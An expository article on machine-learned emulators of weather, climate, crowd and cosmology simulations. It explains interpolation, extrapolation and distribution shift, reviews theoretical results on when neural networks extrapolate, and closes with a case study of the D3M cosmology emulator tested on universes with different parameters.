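# Machine-learned emulators that succeed on tasks they were not trained on

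## What an emulator is and what counts as a task it was not trained on

A machine-learned emulator is a model, usually a neural network, that reproduces the results of a slower computer simulation, or the recorded behaviour of a physical system, with a small fraction of the computation. Researchers use emulators in weather forecasting, climate science, cosmology, fluid dynamics and the simulation of atoms. Although emulators get their accuracy from examples, several have given good answers for storms, climates, universes or equations that their training data lacked, sometimes to the surprise of the people who built or tested them. Others have failed on similar tests. The phrase "not trained on" covers some very different situations, which need to be distinguished before asking why some emulators succeed and others fail.

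### Simulators, emulators and rollouts

*Emulation of physical processes with Emukit* (2021) broadly defines a simulator as any computer program that imitates a real-world system or process. The simulators relevant here do so by solving governing equations, typically in many small time steps. For example, the crowd simulator PiXIE treats pedestrians as bodies acted on by forces and needs on the order of a thousand steps for each simulated second.

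In *Using machine learning to emulate physics-inspired agent-based models*, Smith, Lemiale and colleagues (2025) ran the PiXIE simulator 30,000 times on a room with one exit, varying the door width, crowd size and walking speed. Each run paired an input (the room and the crowd) with an output (how long people took to leave, and how densely they packed around the exit). They then trained a neural network on these pairs. Training means computing the network's output for an input, measuring its distance from the simulator's output (the loss), adjusting the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeating this many times. The trained network doesn't track individual pedestrians or step through time; it is what the Emukit paper calls a "model of a model". A PiXIE run took 11.1 seconds on average, and the trained network took 0.013 seconds.

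Some emulators do not directly copy a simulator. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines emulation as reproducing the behaviour of complex models by simpler means. However, Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, also count networks that learn from observations alone or from a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather made from observations and a physics model. Most weather emulators are of this kind, and most of them learn from ERA5, the European reanalysis.

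Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, described one from Google DeepMind that makes a convenient running example. GraphCast takes in two states of the world's weather, the current one and the one six hours earlier, and puts out the state six hours ahead. A state consists of 227 quantities (temperatures, winds, humidities and so on at various heights) at each of about a million grid points, some 236 million numbers in all. The training data were the ERA5 states from 1979 to 2017, a span of about 57,000 six-hour steps. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, write the prediction step of such models in a form that for GraphCast comes to

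$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t,\; x_{t-\Delta t})$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\Delta t$ is six hours, $f_\theta$ is the network with its adjustable numbers $\theta$, and the hat marks a prediction. The network supplies the change in the weather, which the program adds to the current state. The true rule that carries a system from its state at one moment to its state a fixed time later is its evolution operator, and this formula is an attempt to approximate the atmosphere's.

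Each step of GraphCast predicts six hours ahead. To forecast further, the program feeds the output back in as the next input, and a rollout of $n$ such steps gives a forecast for $n\Delta t$ ahead. A ten-day forecast takes forty steps, and from the third step onwards both inputs are GraphCast's own predictions, including any errors in them. To account for this, Lam and colleagues measured the training loss over several consecutive steps, starting with one and rising to twelve, which is three days. Even an ordinary ten-day forecast is therefore longer than any rollout in training.

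### Inside and outside the training data

The training distribution is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. For GraphCast, it is the weather from 1979 to 2017, in which calm afternoons are common and the most violent hurricanes are rare. Researchers usually test a learned model on new cases from the same distribution. Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on weather from 2018 and later, and found it more accurate than their baseline, the European Centre's best physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. The training data contained no states from those years, but nearly all of them were familiar kinds of weather. An out-of-distribution test is harder because it uses situations that are absent from the training distribution or almost never occur in it.

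When only one parameter varies, it is easy to tell interpolation, which is predicting between known cases, from extrapolation, which is predicting beyond all of them. Smith and colleagues tested both by varying the width of their door. When they trained the network on widths of 1 m and 2 m only, its error in evacuation times at 1.5 m averaged 4.6 seconds. Adding widths of 1.25 m and 1.75 m to the training data reduced this to 3.0 seconds. To test extrapolation, they had the network predict times for a 1 m door. The error was 2.0 seconds after training on widths of 1.5 m and above, and 3.3 seconds after training on only 1.75 m and 2 m. The largest error therefore came from interpolating across a wide gap, while the shorter extrapolation had a smaller error than the ordinary test on familiar widths (2.6 seconds). Some widths may be harder to predict than others, so the comparison is rough,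 but distance from the nearest training examples seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the network was interpolating or extrapolating.

The boundary between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to define for something like the weather. One standard definition counts a new case as interpolation if it lies within the convex hull of the training data, meaning that some weighted average of the training cases reproduces it exactly. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that this almost never happens with more than about a hundred dimensions. GraphCast's states have 236 million dimensions. An ordinary day in 2019 would count as extrapolation, as would the worst storm of the century, so the definition is of little use here. In practice, researchers pick a quantity with physical meaning, such as peak wind or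 global mean temperature, and ask whether its value in the test exceeds those in the training data. Whether a test counts as extrapolation can therefore depend on which quantity they pick.

An application is called zero-shot if the emulator gets no further training for the new task, even if that task is very close to the one it was trained on.

### Seven kinds of departure

A test can depart from training in at least seven ways.

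- New parameter values: the unseen door widths are one case, and the cosmology emulator D3M, tested on simulated universes with different amounts of matter from those in its training data, is another.
- New starting states: Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, placed a single isolated disturbance on a season's average atmosphere, which is smoother than any real day, and ran Huawei's emulator Pangu-Weather from there.
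- A withheld phenomenon: Sun and colleagues, whose work Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) review in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, trained the emulator FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones and then tested it on storms of Category 5, the highest class.
- An event stronger than any on record: the heatwave of 2021 in the Pacific Northwest broke national records by several degrees.
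- A changed climate: Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, started GraphCast and two other emulators from the simulated weather of 2049, in a world 2.9 °C warmer than before industrialisation.
- A new equation: Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, trained a network on equations for a few quantities that change in time, and applied it to equations for quantities that also vary across space.
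- A new use: Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a weather emulator to work out what small changes would have turned Hurricane Fiona, which tracked northward over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm like Sandy, which turned west in 2012 and struck the East Coast of the United States.

*Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) extends this list with moves to another region, to a finer grid, and to data from a differently built simulator. One test may involve several departures. Smith and colleagues trained a network on crowds of up to 600 people, then used it to compare ways of emptying a room of 700 people in stages. The larger crowd is a new parameter value, and the comparison is arguably a new use.

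In several of these cases the inputs are unfamiliar but the correct answer for any given input is unchanged, which statisticians call covariate shift. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to seasons and to climate change, reasoning that mass, momentum and energy obey the same laws in January and July, and in 1980 and 2080. An emulator that had learned those laws would remain accurate when the date changed. With a new equation, the correct answers change too. A warmer climate is an intermediate case for a model like GraphCast. Rackow and colleagues point out that the emulators they tested represent only the atmosphere, so the loss of sea ice in a warmer world alters the weather in a way that the inputs do not fully record.

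### How large a step

Some tests differ only slightly from an emulator's training. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports such a test of MOSAIC, an emulator trained on ERA5. The test replaced ERA5 with the starting states of the European Centre's operational forecasts, a different reconstruction of the same weather at the same 732 moments in 2020. Accuracy fell, although the test involved no unfamiliar storm or climate. Some claimed new uses differ from training by hardly more than this. Lam and colleagues correctly note that GraphCast was "not specifically trained" to forecast cyclone tracks, but the tracks come from running a separate tracking program on the winds and pressures that GraphCast was trained to predict, and the training data include many cyclones.

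Stanley-Clamp and colleagues put a number on the size of a step. They use the energy distance between two sets of data,

$$ED = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the first set and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the second. It compares typical distances between the sets with typical distances within each, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. They trained 336 networks to emulate small-scale processes such as clouds and convection, each on a single season in one region, and tested them on the other seasons. To avoid blaming a network for a season that is simply hard to predict, they divided its error by that of a network trained on the season in question. The ratio tended to rise with the energy distance, with some exceptions for particular outputs. This is useful evidence that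 degradation can be gradual, though it concerns changes of season in one simulated climate.

Researchers disagree on how to label the larger departures from the training data. Lai and colleagues class the forecasting of unseen states of a known system as in-domain, because the same equations produce them, and reserve "out-of-domain" for systems with different equations. By that standard, a forecast for a warmer Earth would seem to be in-domain, but Stanley-Clamp and colleagues treat it as the central example of an out-of-distribution problem. Climate projection is a further step, as Beucler and colleagues explain, because the task is to estimate how the statistics of the weather respond to greenhouse gases and other influences, under conditions for which no observations exist, rather than to forecast next week's weather from a warm starting state.

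### Why failure is the usual expectation

Training lowers the average loss over the training distribution. In the notation of D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, the quantity to minimise is

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

where $P$ is the training distribution, $f$ the learned function and $\ell$ the loss on one case. Situations that $P$ leaves out contribute nothing to this average, so the function can do anything at all there without penalty. Suppose the data are pairs $(x, x^2)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1. The function $x^2$ fits them perfectly. So does a function that equals $x^2$ up to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At $x = 2$ the first gives 4 and the second gives 1, and no quantity of extra data between 0 and 1 would help anyone choose between them.

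Training on a few examples of a rare event helps an emulator only slightly more than training on none. A storm that accounts for a handful of GraphCast's 57,000 training steps barely changes the average error, however badly the network predicts it. Squared error is also a problem because, when several outcomes are possible, the single forecast that minimises its expected value is their mean. Beucler and colleagues note that this favours smooth forecasts with muted extremes.

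D'Amour and colleagues showed that having many functions that fit the training data causes problems in practice. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random starting numbers. The networks scored equally well on held-out data but diverged on tests under other conditions. Their examples came from medical imaging, language and other fields outside physical emulation, but the same reasoning applies to emulators. If good and bad functions score equally well on the ordinary test, there is no guarantee of getting a good one. Rackow and colleagues make a similar point about weather emulators, which are trained only to score well on average a few days ahead. They write that one cannot assume in advance that such models have learned physics that holds in other climates.

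An emulator may still succeed on a task it was not trained on. Many functions fit the training data, and the network's design and training procedure favour some of them, possibly the right ones. Hakim and Masanam found that their isolated disturbances spread outward in Pangu-Weather at physically plausible speeds. They had expected the disturbances to upset the weather across the whole globe at once, since nothing in the model's training ruled that out.

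### Rule or resemblance

Such a success has two possible explanations. The emulator may have learned a good approximation to the evolution operator that also holds for states unlike those in the training data, or the test may have resembled the training data more than it seemed to. Hakim and Masanam describe these alternatives as encoded dynamics and pattern matching.

Accurate forecasts alone cannot decide between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that predicted the paths of planets very well. Researchers then trained it further on a few examples of the force acting on a planet, to test whether it would extend them in line with Newton's law. The force law implied by its predictions was nonsense. One can object that a network might predict orbits correctly without representing force at all, and that this might be enough for a forecaster. Still, nobody could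 have guessed the result from the accuracy of the predicted orbits.

A task's resemblance to the training data can also be hard to spot. In April 2024, Dubai had roughly twice the highest rainfall for the region in GraphCast's training data, and GraphCast forecast it up to eight days ahead. According to Messori and colleagues, Sun and colleagues attribute this success, which looks like a clear case of extrapolation, to dynamically similar storms elsewhere in the world that were in the training data.

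## What theory predicts about extrapolation

Theorems that assume almost nothing about the system or the network give little reason to expect accurate extrapolation. Under further assumptions, extrapolation can be accurate and occasionally exact. What theory predicts for a real emulator therefore depends on which of these assumptions the emulator meets, and how closely.

### Guarantees that weaken with distance

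Most mathematical guarantees for learned models require the test cases to come from the same distribution as the training data. Versions for other test cases exist, and Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, give their typical form. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\text{error}_{\mu}(\hat f)\;\lesssim\;\text{error}_{\varrho}(\hat f)+D(\mu,\varrho)$$

where $\hat f$ is the learned function, $\varrho$ the training distribution, $\mu$ the test distribution, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". In words, the error on unfamiliar cases is no larger than the error on familiar ones plus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions. The penalty is often the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move a typical point of one distribution to turn it into the other.

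This bound is weak because it holds for almost any function that doesn't change too steeply. More training data can shrink the first term but not the penalty, which also grows with the number of inputs. If training covers the range from 0 to 1 on each of $d$ inputs, and the test covers 0 to $1+\delta$, the distance is about $\delta\sqrt{d}$. Widening every range by 10% therefore increases the penalty a hundred times more with 10,000 inputs than with one, and for a weather emulator with hundreds of millions of inputs the bound is close to useless. But it is only an upper limit, so a large value doesn't mean the error will be large.

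No general theorem can do much better, because functions that agree on the training range can differ outside it, as $x^2$ and the rival that goes flat at 1 do. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the example of two smooth functions, the sine and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, which never differ by more than about 0.007 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. At $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the flexibility of neural networks, which build in almost no assumptions about the process behind the data.

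### A ReLU network beyond its data

Many functions can fit the same training data, but for ReLU networks, a common type, we know roughly which one training produces. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of such units computes a function made of straight pieces. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that along any line leading away from the origin, the network's output quickly approaches a straight line outside the training data. The proof covers two-layer networks in an idealised limit (infinite width, infinitely small training steps), where the slope approaches its final value at a rate of $1/t$ with distance $t$. In experiments with other depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the output outside the training data.

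A ReLU network that fits $x^2$ almost perfectly between $-1$ and $1$ continues beyond $1$ along a line of slope about 2, because that is the slope of $x^2$ at the right-hand edge. At $x=3$ it gives about $1+2\times 2=5$, but the right answer is 9. The error at any $x$ beyond 1 is about $(x-1)^2$, which is 0.01 at $x=1.1$ and 81 at $x=10$. More data between $-1$ and $1$ would bring the final slope closer to 2, and the prediction closer to 5. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for ReLU networks fitted to $x^2$ on $[-3,3]$. Extra data positions the linear pieces better inside the range, but the last piece still extends outward forever. Networks whose units level off give a constant instead of a line. Both kinds of network still produce an answer outside the range, with no indication that it may be wrong.

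Xu and colleagues saw similar failures with cosines, square roots and quadratic functions of several variables. These failures come from a mismatch between the network and the target function. Two-layer networks whose units squared their inputs extrapolated quadratics well, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. A linear target suits a ReLU network, and Xu and colleagues proved that the network will extrapolate it correctly if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant in training, or allowed some inputs only one sign, the networks extrapolated even linear functions badly. An emulator has the same problem with a parameter if all its training runs share one value of it. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a related pattern in image recognition. A network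 trained on the digits 0 to 4 separated those cleanly in its internal features but left 5 to 9 mixed together.

### Unseen regimes in learned dynamics

Many systems that change over time can settle into more than one long-term behaviour. Each behaviour is an attractor, and the set of starting states that lead to it is its basin. The Duffing oscillator, for example, can behave like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, asked whether a model trained only on trajectories that end in one valley can predict those that end in the other.

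Their main negative theorem shows that, among models flexible enough to approximate any smooth system, infinitely many have zero error throughout the training basin but an error of at least some fixed $\varepsilon$ outside it. Neither more data from the same basin nor a different loss function can rule these models out.

Göring and colleagues tested whether training finds the bad models that the theorem shows can exist. They trained three widely used types of model 50 times each on four trajectories from one basin of the Duffing oscillator, and all three types failed to generalise to the other basin. The same architectures could learn both basins from data covering both, so they had the capacity to represent the right answer. They then took recurrent networks that already predicted both basins well and continued training them on one. The error on the other basin rose about twentyfold while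 the error on the training basin stayed roughly the same, so the extra training had moved the networks away from a correct solution. They also found that recurrent networks nearly always begin with a single attractor when given the small random starting values that make training practicable. This further biases the networks against a system with two attractors.

These results give little reason to doubt emulators of systems with a single attractor. One sufficiently long trajectory of such a system samples its long-term behaviour, even if the motion is chaotic, so the emulator needs only ordinary generalisation. But Göring and colleagues suspect that most complex natural systems, including the climate, have several attractors.

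Models sometimes succeed in basins they were not trained on. *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) applies a reservoir computer, a recurrent network with fixed random internal connections and a trained output, to a pendulum swinging above three magnets. After training on trajectories that ended at one magnet, it predicted motion towards the others, in many set-ups about as well as a network trained on all three. This is compatible with the theorem, which establishes that bad fits exist but not that every method must choose one. One possible explanation is that the pendulum passes near all the magnets before it settles, so trajectories from one basin already sample most of the forces.

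A change of parameter can also move a system into a new regime. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, studied models trained on a system at many parameter values. In a real system, a parameter usually affects only a few of the interactions between variables. In Lorenz's three-variable model of convection, the heating parameter changes one of the nine entries in the table of how each variable's rate of change responds to each variable. A flexible model lets the parameter alter all nine, and the training data don't fully determine the spurious effects. These may be too small to notice within the training range, but they grow in proportion to the parameter, and far enough outside that range they can create a tipping point that the real system lacks. The proposed remedies include a penalty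 on unnecessary parameter effects and separate features for the position of an equilibrium and the dynamics around it. With these remedies, Trede and colleagues report accurate zero-shot predictions across real tipping points, though their analysis relies on parameters that enter the equations linearly.

### When the data fix the rule

Extrapolation can also be exact. Consider heat spreading along a rod, with the temperature $u_i$ recorded at evenly spaced points. In one time step, a simple simulator replaces each temperature with a weighted sum of itself and its two neighbours:

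$$u_i^{\text{new}} = a\,u_{i-1}+b\,u_i+c\,u_{i+1}$$

Suppose the true weights are $a=0.25$, $b=0.5$ and $c=0.25$, and the emulator has this form with the three weights unknown. Each point of a training example supplies one equation, so three independent neighbourhoods determine the weights. One example with a single hot spot is enough. If the temperatures along the rod start at 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 one step later, the three nonzero values are the weights. The emulator then has zero error on every temperature profile, even one a thousand times hotter than anything in training, for which a penalty based on distance would be enormous.

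Now suppose the same emulator is trained on a wave that repeats every four points: 1, 0, −1, 0, and so on. The left and right neighbours of every point are equal and opposite, so adding the same amount to $a$ and $c$ doesn't change the predictions. The weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 therefore fit the data as perfectly as the true ones. But on a rod at a uniform 1 degree, the true rule keeps the temperature constant, whereas these weights multiply it by 1.5 at each step, so it reaches about 58 degrees after ten steps. More waves of the same length would not reveal the error, whatever their height or position along the rod, because their neighbours are also equal and opposite, but one profile with a different wavelength would.

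A general theorem in *How much can one learn a partial differential equation from its solution?* (2022) shows that two snapshots of one solution determine an equation's constant coefficients if the initial state contains enough wavelengths. *IDENT Review* (2025) states that this condition is also necessary for linear equations. Coefficients that vary from place to place require more wavelengths and more snapshots. Diffusion smooths away fine structure over time, so later snapshots of the same solution add little information. *IDENT Review* notes that this makes it intrinsically hard to learn the full map from one state to the next from a single trajectory without assuming a form for the equation.

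The emulator of the rod needed so little data because its form included two facts about heat. The first is locality, which means that over a short step, each new temperature depends only on the old temperatures at that point and its neighbours. The second is a symmetry, which means that the same rule applies at every point. Without these facts, each new temperature on a rod of 100 points could depend on all 100 old ones, which gives 10,000 unknown weights and requires at least 100 independent training profiles. If the emulator must also weight the left and right neighbours equally ($a=c$) and conserve heat ($a+b+c=1$), only one unknown remains, and even the single wave determines it.

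Such assumptions help only when they are true. If half of the rod is copper and half is steel, a single rule for the whole rod will be wrong somewhere. If the metal conducts differently when hot, no three constants can describe it, and its behaviour at a thousand degrees is again unknown. For a nonlinear system with local rules, an emulator can usually extrapolate, at best, to states that are new as a whole but made up of neighbourhoods resembling those in training. This is one way that a storm with no precedent in its own region could still be predictable from storms elsewhere.

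Researchers can also build in knowledge of the nonlinear part of a rule. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks, which pass information between linked objects, to predict how bodies move under gravity. With masses, positions and velocities as inputs, the networks extrapolated poorly to unseen masses and distances. Extrapolation improved when the networks were also given, for each pair of bodies, the mass times the separation vector divided by the cube of the distance. This quantity adds no information, since a network could compute it from the original inputs, but it leaves only a nearly linear sum to learn. *Robust extrapolation in nuclear mass predictions using physics-related activation functions* (Kim, Chae and Smith, 2025) reports a similar effect with measured data. Replacing a network's standard nonlinear functions with ones related to nuclear physics significantly improved its predictions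 of the masses of the outermost measured nuclei after training on the inner region of the chart.

Göring and colleagues prove a positive theorem of the same kind. The method SINDy fits a system's equations as a combination of terms from a fixed list. If the list contains the right terms, one trajectory from one basin generally determines the behaviour in all the others. The exception is a trajectory that also satisfies an algebraic equation, which makes the terms interchangeable, much as the single wave did on the rod. When the researchers removed the cubic term that the Duffing equation needs, SINDy mispredicted the system's behaviour outside the training region.

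Experimenters who can choose the training cases may be able to choose ones that improve extrapolation. *Learning where to learn* (2025) does this by adjusting the training distribution to lower the error over a set of target distributions. The method is so far a proof of concept, using simple, low-dimensional families of distributions.

### The 2026 theorem on stable extrapolation

Few emulators have a form as convenient as three unknown weights. In a paper submitted in September 2026, Adcock and colleagues assume that the target is smooth instead of assuming that its exact form is known. They require it to be holomorphic, meaning it has a convergent power series around every point of its domain. Its values on a small interval determine its values throughout the domain. The parabola $x^2$ is holomorphic, but a curve that follows $x^2$ up to 1 and then goes flat is not.

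Uniqueness alone isn't enough, because small errors in the data can grow. Suppose someone fits a tenth-degree polynomial on $[-1,1]$ and evaluates it at $x=2$. Errors in the fit can grow by a factor of more than 200,000. Adcock and colleagues measure this danger with the constant

$$\Delta(\mathcal M;\varrho,\mu)=\sup_{g_1\neq g_2\in\mathcal M}\frac{\text{largest difference between } g_1 \text{ and } g_2 \text{ on the test region}}{\text{average difference between them on the training data}}$$

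where $\mathcal M$ is the set of functions that the model can represent and the average is a root mean square. For an unrestricted network the constant is infinite, since two functions can agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. The proof works by finding sets of polynomials for which it stays small while some member of the set is still close to the target. The error on the test region is then at most $\Delta$ times the error on familiar cases, plus terms for how well the set can approximate the target. The shift now multiplies the familiar error instead of adding a fixed amount to it, so more data can reduce both.

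In the main theorem, the inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ range over $[-1,1]$ in training, and the test region $D_\omega$ is the larger box in which input $i$ ranges over $[-\omega_i,\omega_i]$. With $m$ random training examples, the fitted function satisfies, with high probability,

$$\sup_{x\in D_\omega}|f(x)-\hat f(x)|\;\lesssim\; C\left(\frac{m}{\log^4 m}\right)^{1-1/p}+\frac{\lVert e\rVert_2}{\log^2 m}$$

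where $e$ is the noise in the training outputs, $C$ does not depend on $m$, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1. Leaving noise aside, the error at every point of the larger box falls towards zero as a power of the amount of data. With $p=1/2$, doubling the data roughly halves it, apart from the logarithm. It makes no difference how the test cases are spread over the box, and all of them may lie outside the training range.

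The size of the box depends on a budget:

$$\sum_i b_i\left(\zeta(\omega_i)^{2/p-1}-1\right)<\varepsilon,\qquad \zeta(\omega)=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}$$

Here $b_i$ is large if the function is rough in input $i$ and small if it is very smooth, and $\varepsilon$ is the total available for extrapolation across all inputs. (A companion condition requires the terms to shrink fast enough as $i$ increases.) Any step beyond the training range uses up part of $\varepsilon$. With $p=1/2$, doubling the range of an input uses about 18 times as much as widening it by 10%. Inputs in which the function is very smooth use little, so one can go far beyond the data in those, and under suitable conditions the $\omega_i$ can grow without limit along the list of inputs. This has been called a "blessing of high dimensionality". In one dimension, convergence is exponential within the training range but much slower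 under stable extrapolation. With very many inputs, the error within the training range already falls only as a power of $m$, and extrapolation to a box wider by a constant factor can keep the same power.

Matching results have been proved for neural networks and neural operators. Neural operators map whole functions to functions, as an emulator does when it turns an initial flow into a later one. For operators, a wider box of inputs can include inputs rougher than any in training.

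The numerical tests used more ordinary methods than the proofs. Standard networks learned formulas for physical devices from a public test library. For a circuit with six inputs, the error fell as $m^{-0.4}$ on the training range and as $m^{-0.19}$ when every range was 30% wider. Halving the error therefore required about 6 times as much data on the training range and about 38 times as much on the wider ranges. For a piston with seven inputs and ranges 40% wider, the exponent fell from 0.44 to 0.21. The extrapolation is modest, since a typical test case for the circuit exceeds the training range in only one or two inputs. Fourier neural operators, a popular design for emulating flows, gave similar results on the Navier–Stokes equations with rougher starting states. Their error also fell, though slowly, when a porous medium changed from smoothly varying to piecewise constant. In separate tests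 with polynomials, the error kept falling in boxes with $\omega=1.8$, although the theorem's guarantee for the test function extends only to about 1.34.

Adcock and colleagues acknowledge several gaps between their theorem and practice. The theory requires holomorphy, which many physical problems lack. The networks in the proof are handcrafted to imitate polynomials, with only certain values allowed for their internal weights, and building them requires knowing the size of the test region. The standard networks in the experiments were built without that information, and why they still extrapolated is an open problem. The theory assumes bounded training inputs, while the flow experiments drew theirs from Gaussian distributions. It covers one operator at a time, so it does not apply to new equations. It also excludes extrapolation in time, and therefore the error that accumulates over a long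 rollout. Noise in the training data limits the guaranteed accuracy. If every training output may be off by one part in a million, then with $p=1/2$ the best guaranteed accuracy is on the order of one part in ten thousand. That is a mild restriction for an emulator trained on a precise simulator, and probably a more serious one for an emulator trained on reanalysis.

### What would and would not be surprising

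Given these results, we should expect an emulator that applies the same local rule everywhere to handle a larger domain or a new arrangement of familiar patterns. It should also handle parameter values moderately outside the training range, if the system responds smoothly to the parameter and the training runs varied it. Restrictions on what a network can represent may even make an emulator more accurate than the solver that produced its training data. In all these cases, the error should grow as the test moves further from the training data, but it would be surprising if an emulator with the right structure and varied data failed close to its training range.

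Success is harder to explain when neither the training data nor the network's design determines the answer. Examples would be correct behaviour in a basin that no training trajectory visited or approached, an accurate response to a parameter that never varied in training, or the right outcome beyond a tipping point. None of these theorems guarantees a correct answer for an equation absent from training either. It is hard to say in advance whether theory would explain a large weather emulator's success. Its training data are varied, but nobody has shown that the atmosphere's evolution operator meets the smoothness conditions, or that ordinary training selects a rule that holds outside the data.

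## A cosmology emulator tested on universes with different parameters

The cosmology emulator D3M (Deep Density Displacement Model) was trained only on data from universes with the same amount of matter and the same strength of initial fluctuations. It still gave accurate results for universes in which one or the other was very different. D3M therefore seemed to respond accurately to parameters that had never varied in training, which would be hard to explain on general grounds.

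### From straight lines to clusters

Matter in the early universe was spread almost evenly. Gravity amplified the slight differences in density and drew matter into clusters and filaments with nearly empty voids between them. Cosmologists reproduce this process with N-body simulations, which start from a regular grid of particles, shift each one slightly, and compute their mutual gravity, sometimes over thousands of time steps. The result is a displacement field, which gives the vector $\Psi(q)$ from each particle's grid point $q$ to its final position $x = q + \Psi(q)$.

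A quick estimate of this field is the Zel'dovich approximation, in which every particle continues in a straight line along its initial displacement:

$$\Psi_{\text{ZA}}(q,t)=\frac{D(t)}{D(t_0)}\,\Psi(q,t_0)$$

Here $t_0$ is an early time and $D$ is the linear growth factor, which measures how much small fluctuations have grown. The approximation works well while fluctuations are small, but it sends particles straight through the clusters that should capture them. Second-order Lagrangian perturbation theory (2LPT) adds a correction that bends each path, and cosmologists often use it when they need many simulations that take little computing time.

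In *Learning to Predict the Cosmological Structure Formation* (2018), He, Li and colleagues trained D3M to turn the Zel'dovich field for the present day into the true one, which they took from FastPM, a simulator that itself approximates a full N-body simulation. They generated 10,000 pairs of fields and used 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Each pair described 32³ (about 33,000) particles in a cube 600 million light-years across. The network was a U-Net, a design from image processing that condenses its input onto coarser grids and then expands it again, copying fine detail across at each level. It had about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, and the loss was the mean squared error of the displacements.

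Every pair had the same matter density, $\Omega_m = 0.3089$ (matter's share of the universe's total energy today), and the same primordial amplitude $A_s$, which sets the strength of the initial fluctuations. Only the random pattern of the fluctuations differed between pairs. D3M did not receive $\Omega_m$ or $A_s$ as an input.

### Accuracy at the new parameters

He and colleagues then changed one parameter at a time, without retraining the emulator, and ran 1,000 simulations at each new setting. The average relative errors in the displacements were as follows.

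| Universe | D3M | 2LPT |
|---|---|---|
| Training parameters | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| Primordial amplitude × 1.8 | 3.9% | 15.5% |
| Primordial amplitude × 0.2 | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Matter density 0.5 | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Matter density 0.1 | 2.5% | 4.3% |

D3M had a smaller error than 2LPT in every row. Its error was even lower at a matter density of 0.1 than at the training parameters, but that universe is easier to predict. With the primordial amplitude held fixed, less matter means weaker clustering, and 2LPT's error fell by more than half. Using 2LPT's error as a rough measure of difficulty, D3M kept its advantage in the two strongly clustered universes, where its error was a quarter of 2LPT's, compared with 30% at the training parameters. In the two weakly clustered universes, it was almost 60%. The clearest sign of degradation is at the low amplitude, where the task became easier for 2LPT but D3M's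 relative error still rose. Part of that rise comes from the measure, since the displacements there are less than half as large and an error of the same size is a larger fraction of them.

Averages over particles hide differences between large and small scales. To look at these separately, He and colleagues used the transfer function

$$T(k)=\sqrt{\frac{P_{\text{pred}}(k)}{P_{\text{true}}(k)}}$$

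where the power spectrum $P(k)$ measures the strength of fluctuations with wavelength $2\pi/k$. A small $k$ therefore means a large scale. If $T$ is 0.9, the predicted fluctuations at that scale are 10% too weak. A perfect $T$ doesn't guarantee that the clumps are in the right places, so the researchers also computed a correlation coefficient between the predicted and true fields.

At $k=0.5$ (in units of $h\,\text{Mpc}^{-1}$), a scale of about 60 million light-years, the density field from 2LPT had a $T$ of 0.74 at the training parameters and 0.49 at the high amplitude, compared with 0.99 and 0.98 for D3M. At the low amplitude, however, 2LPT was more accurate on the largest scales, in both the transfer function and the correlation. Fluctuations on those scales are still small, so perturbation theory is close to exact, and a network with an error of about a percent can't improve on it. He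 and colleagues report that D3M was more accurate beyond about $k=0.08$, but their figures for $T$ at $k=0.5$ are 0.98 for 2LPT and 1.03 for D3M, which puts 2LPT slightly closer to the correct value of 1. At a matter density of 0.1, they claim an advantage for D3M only above $k=0.1$.

### The elephants

Siyu He and colleagues called the result striking and wrote that D3M could "accurately extrapolate far beyond its training data". In the headline of its press release, *The First AI Simulation of the Universe Is Fast and Accurate* (2019), the Simons Foundation added that even the creators didn't know how the model worked. Shirley Ho, one of the researchers, compared the model to image-recognition software that learns from pictures of cats and dogs and can then recognise elephants, and called this "a great mystery to be solved".

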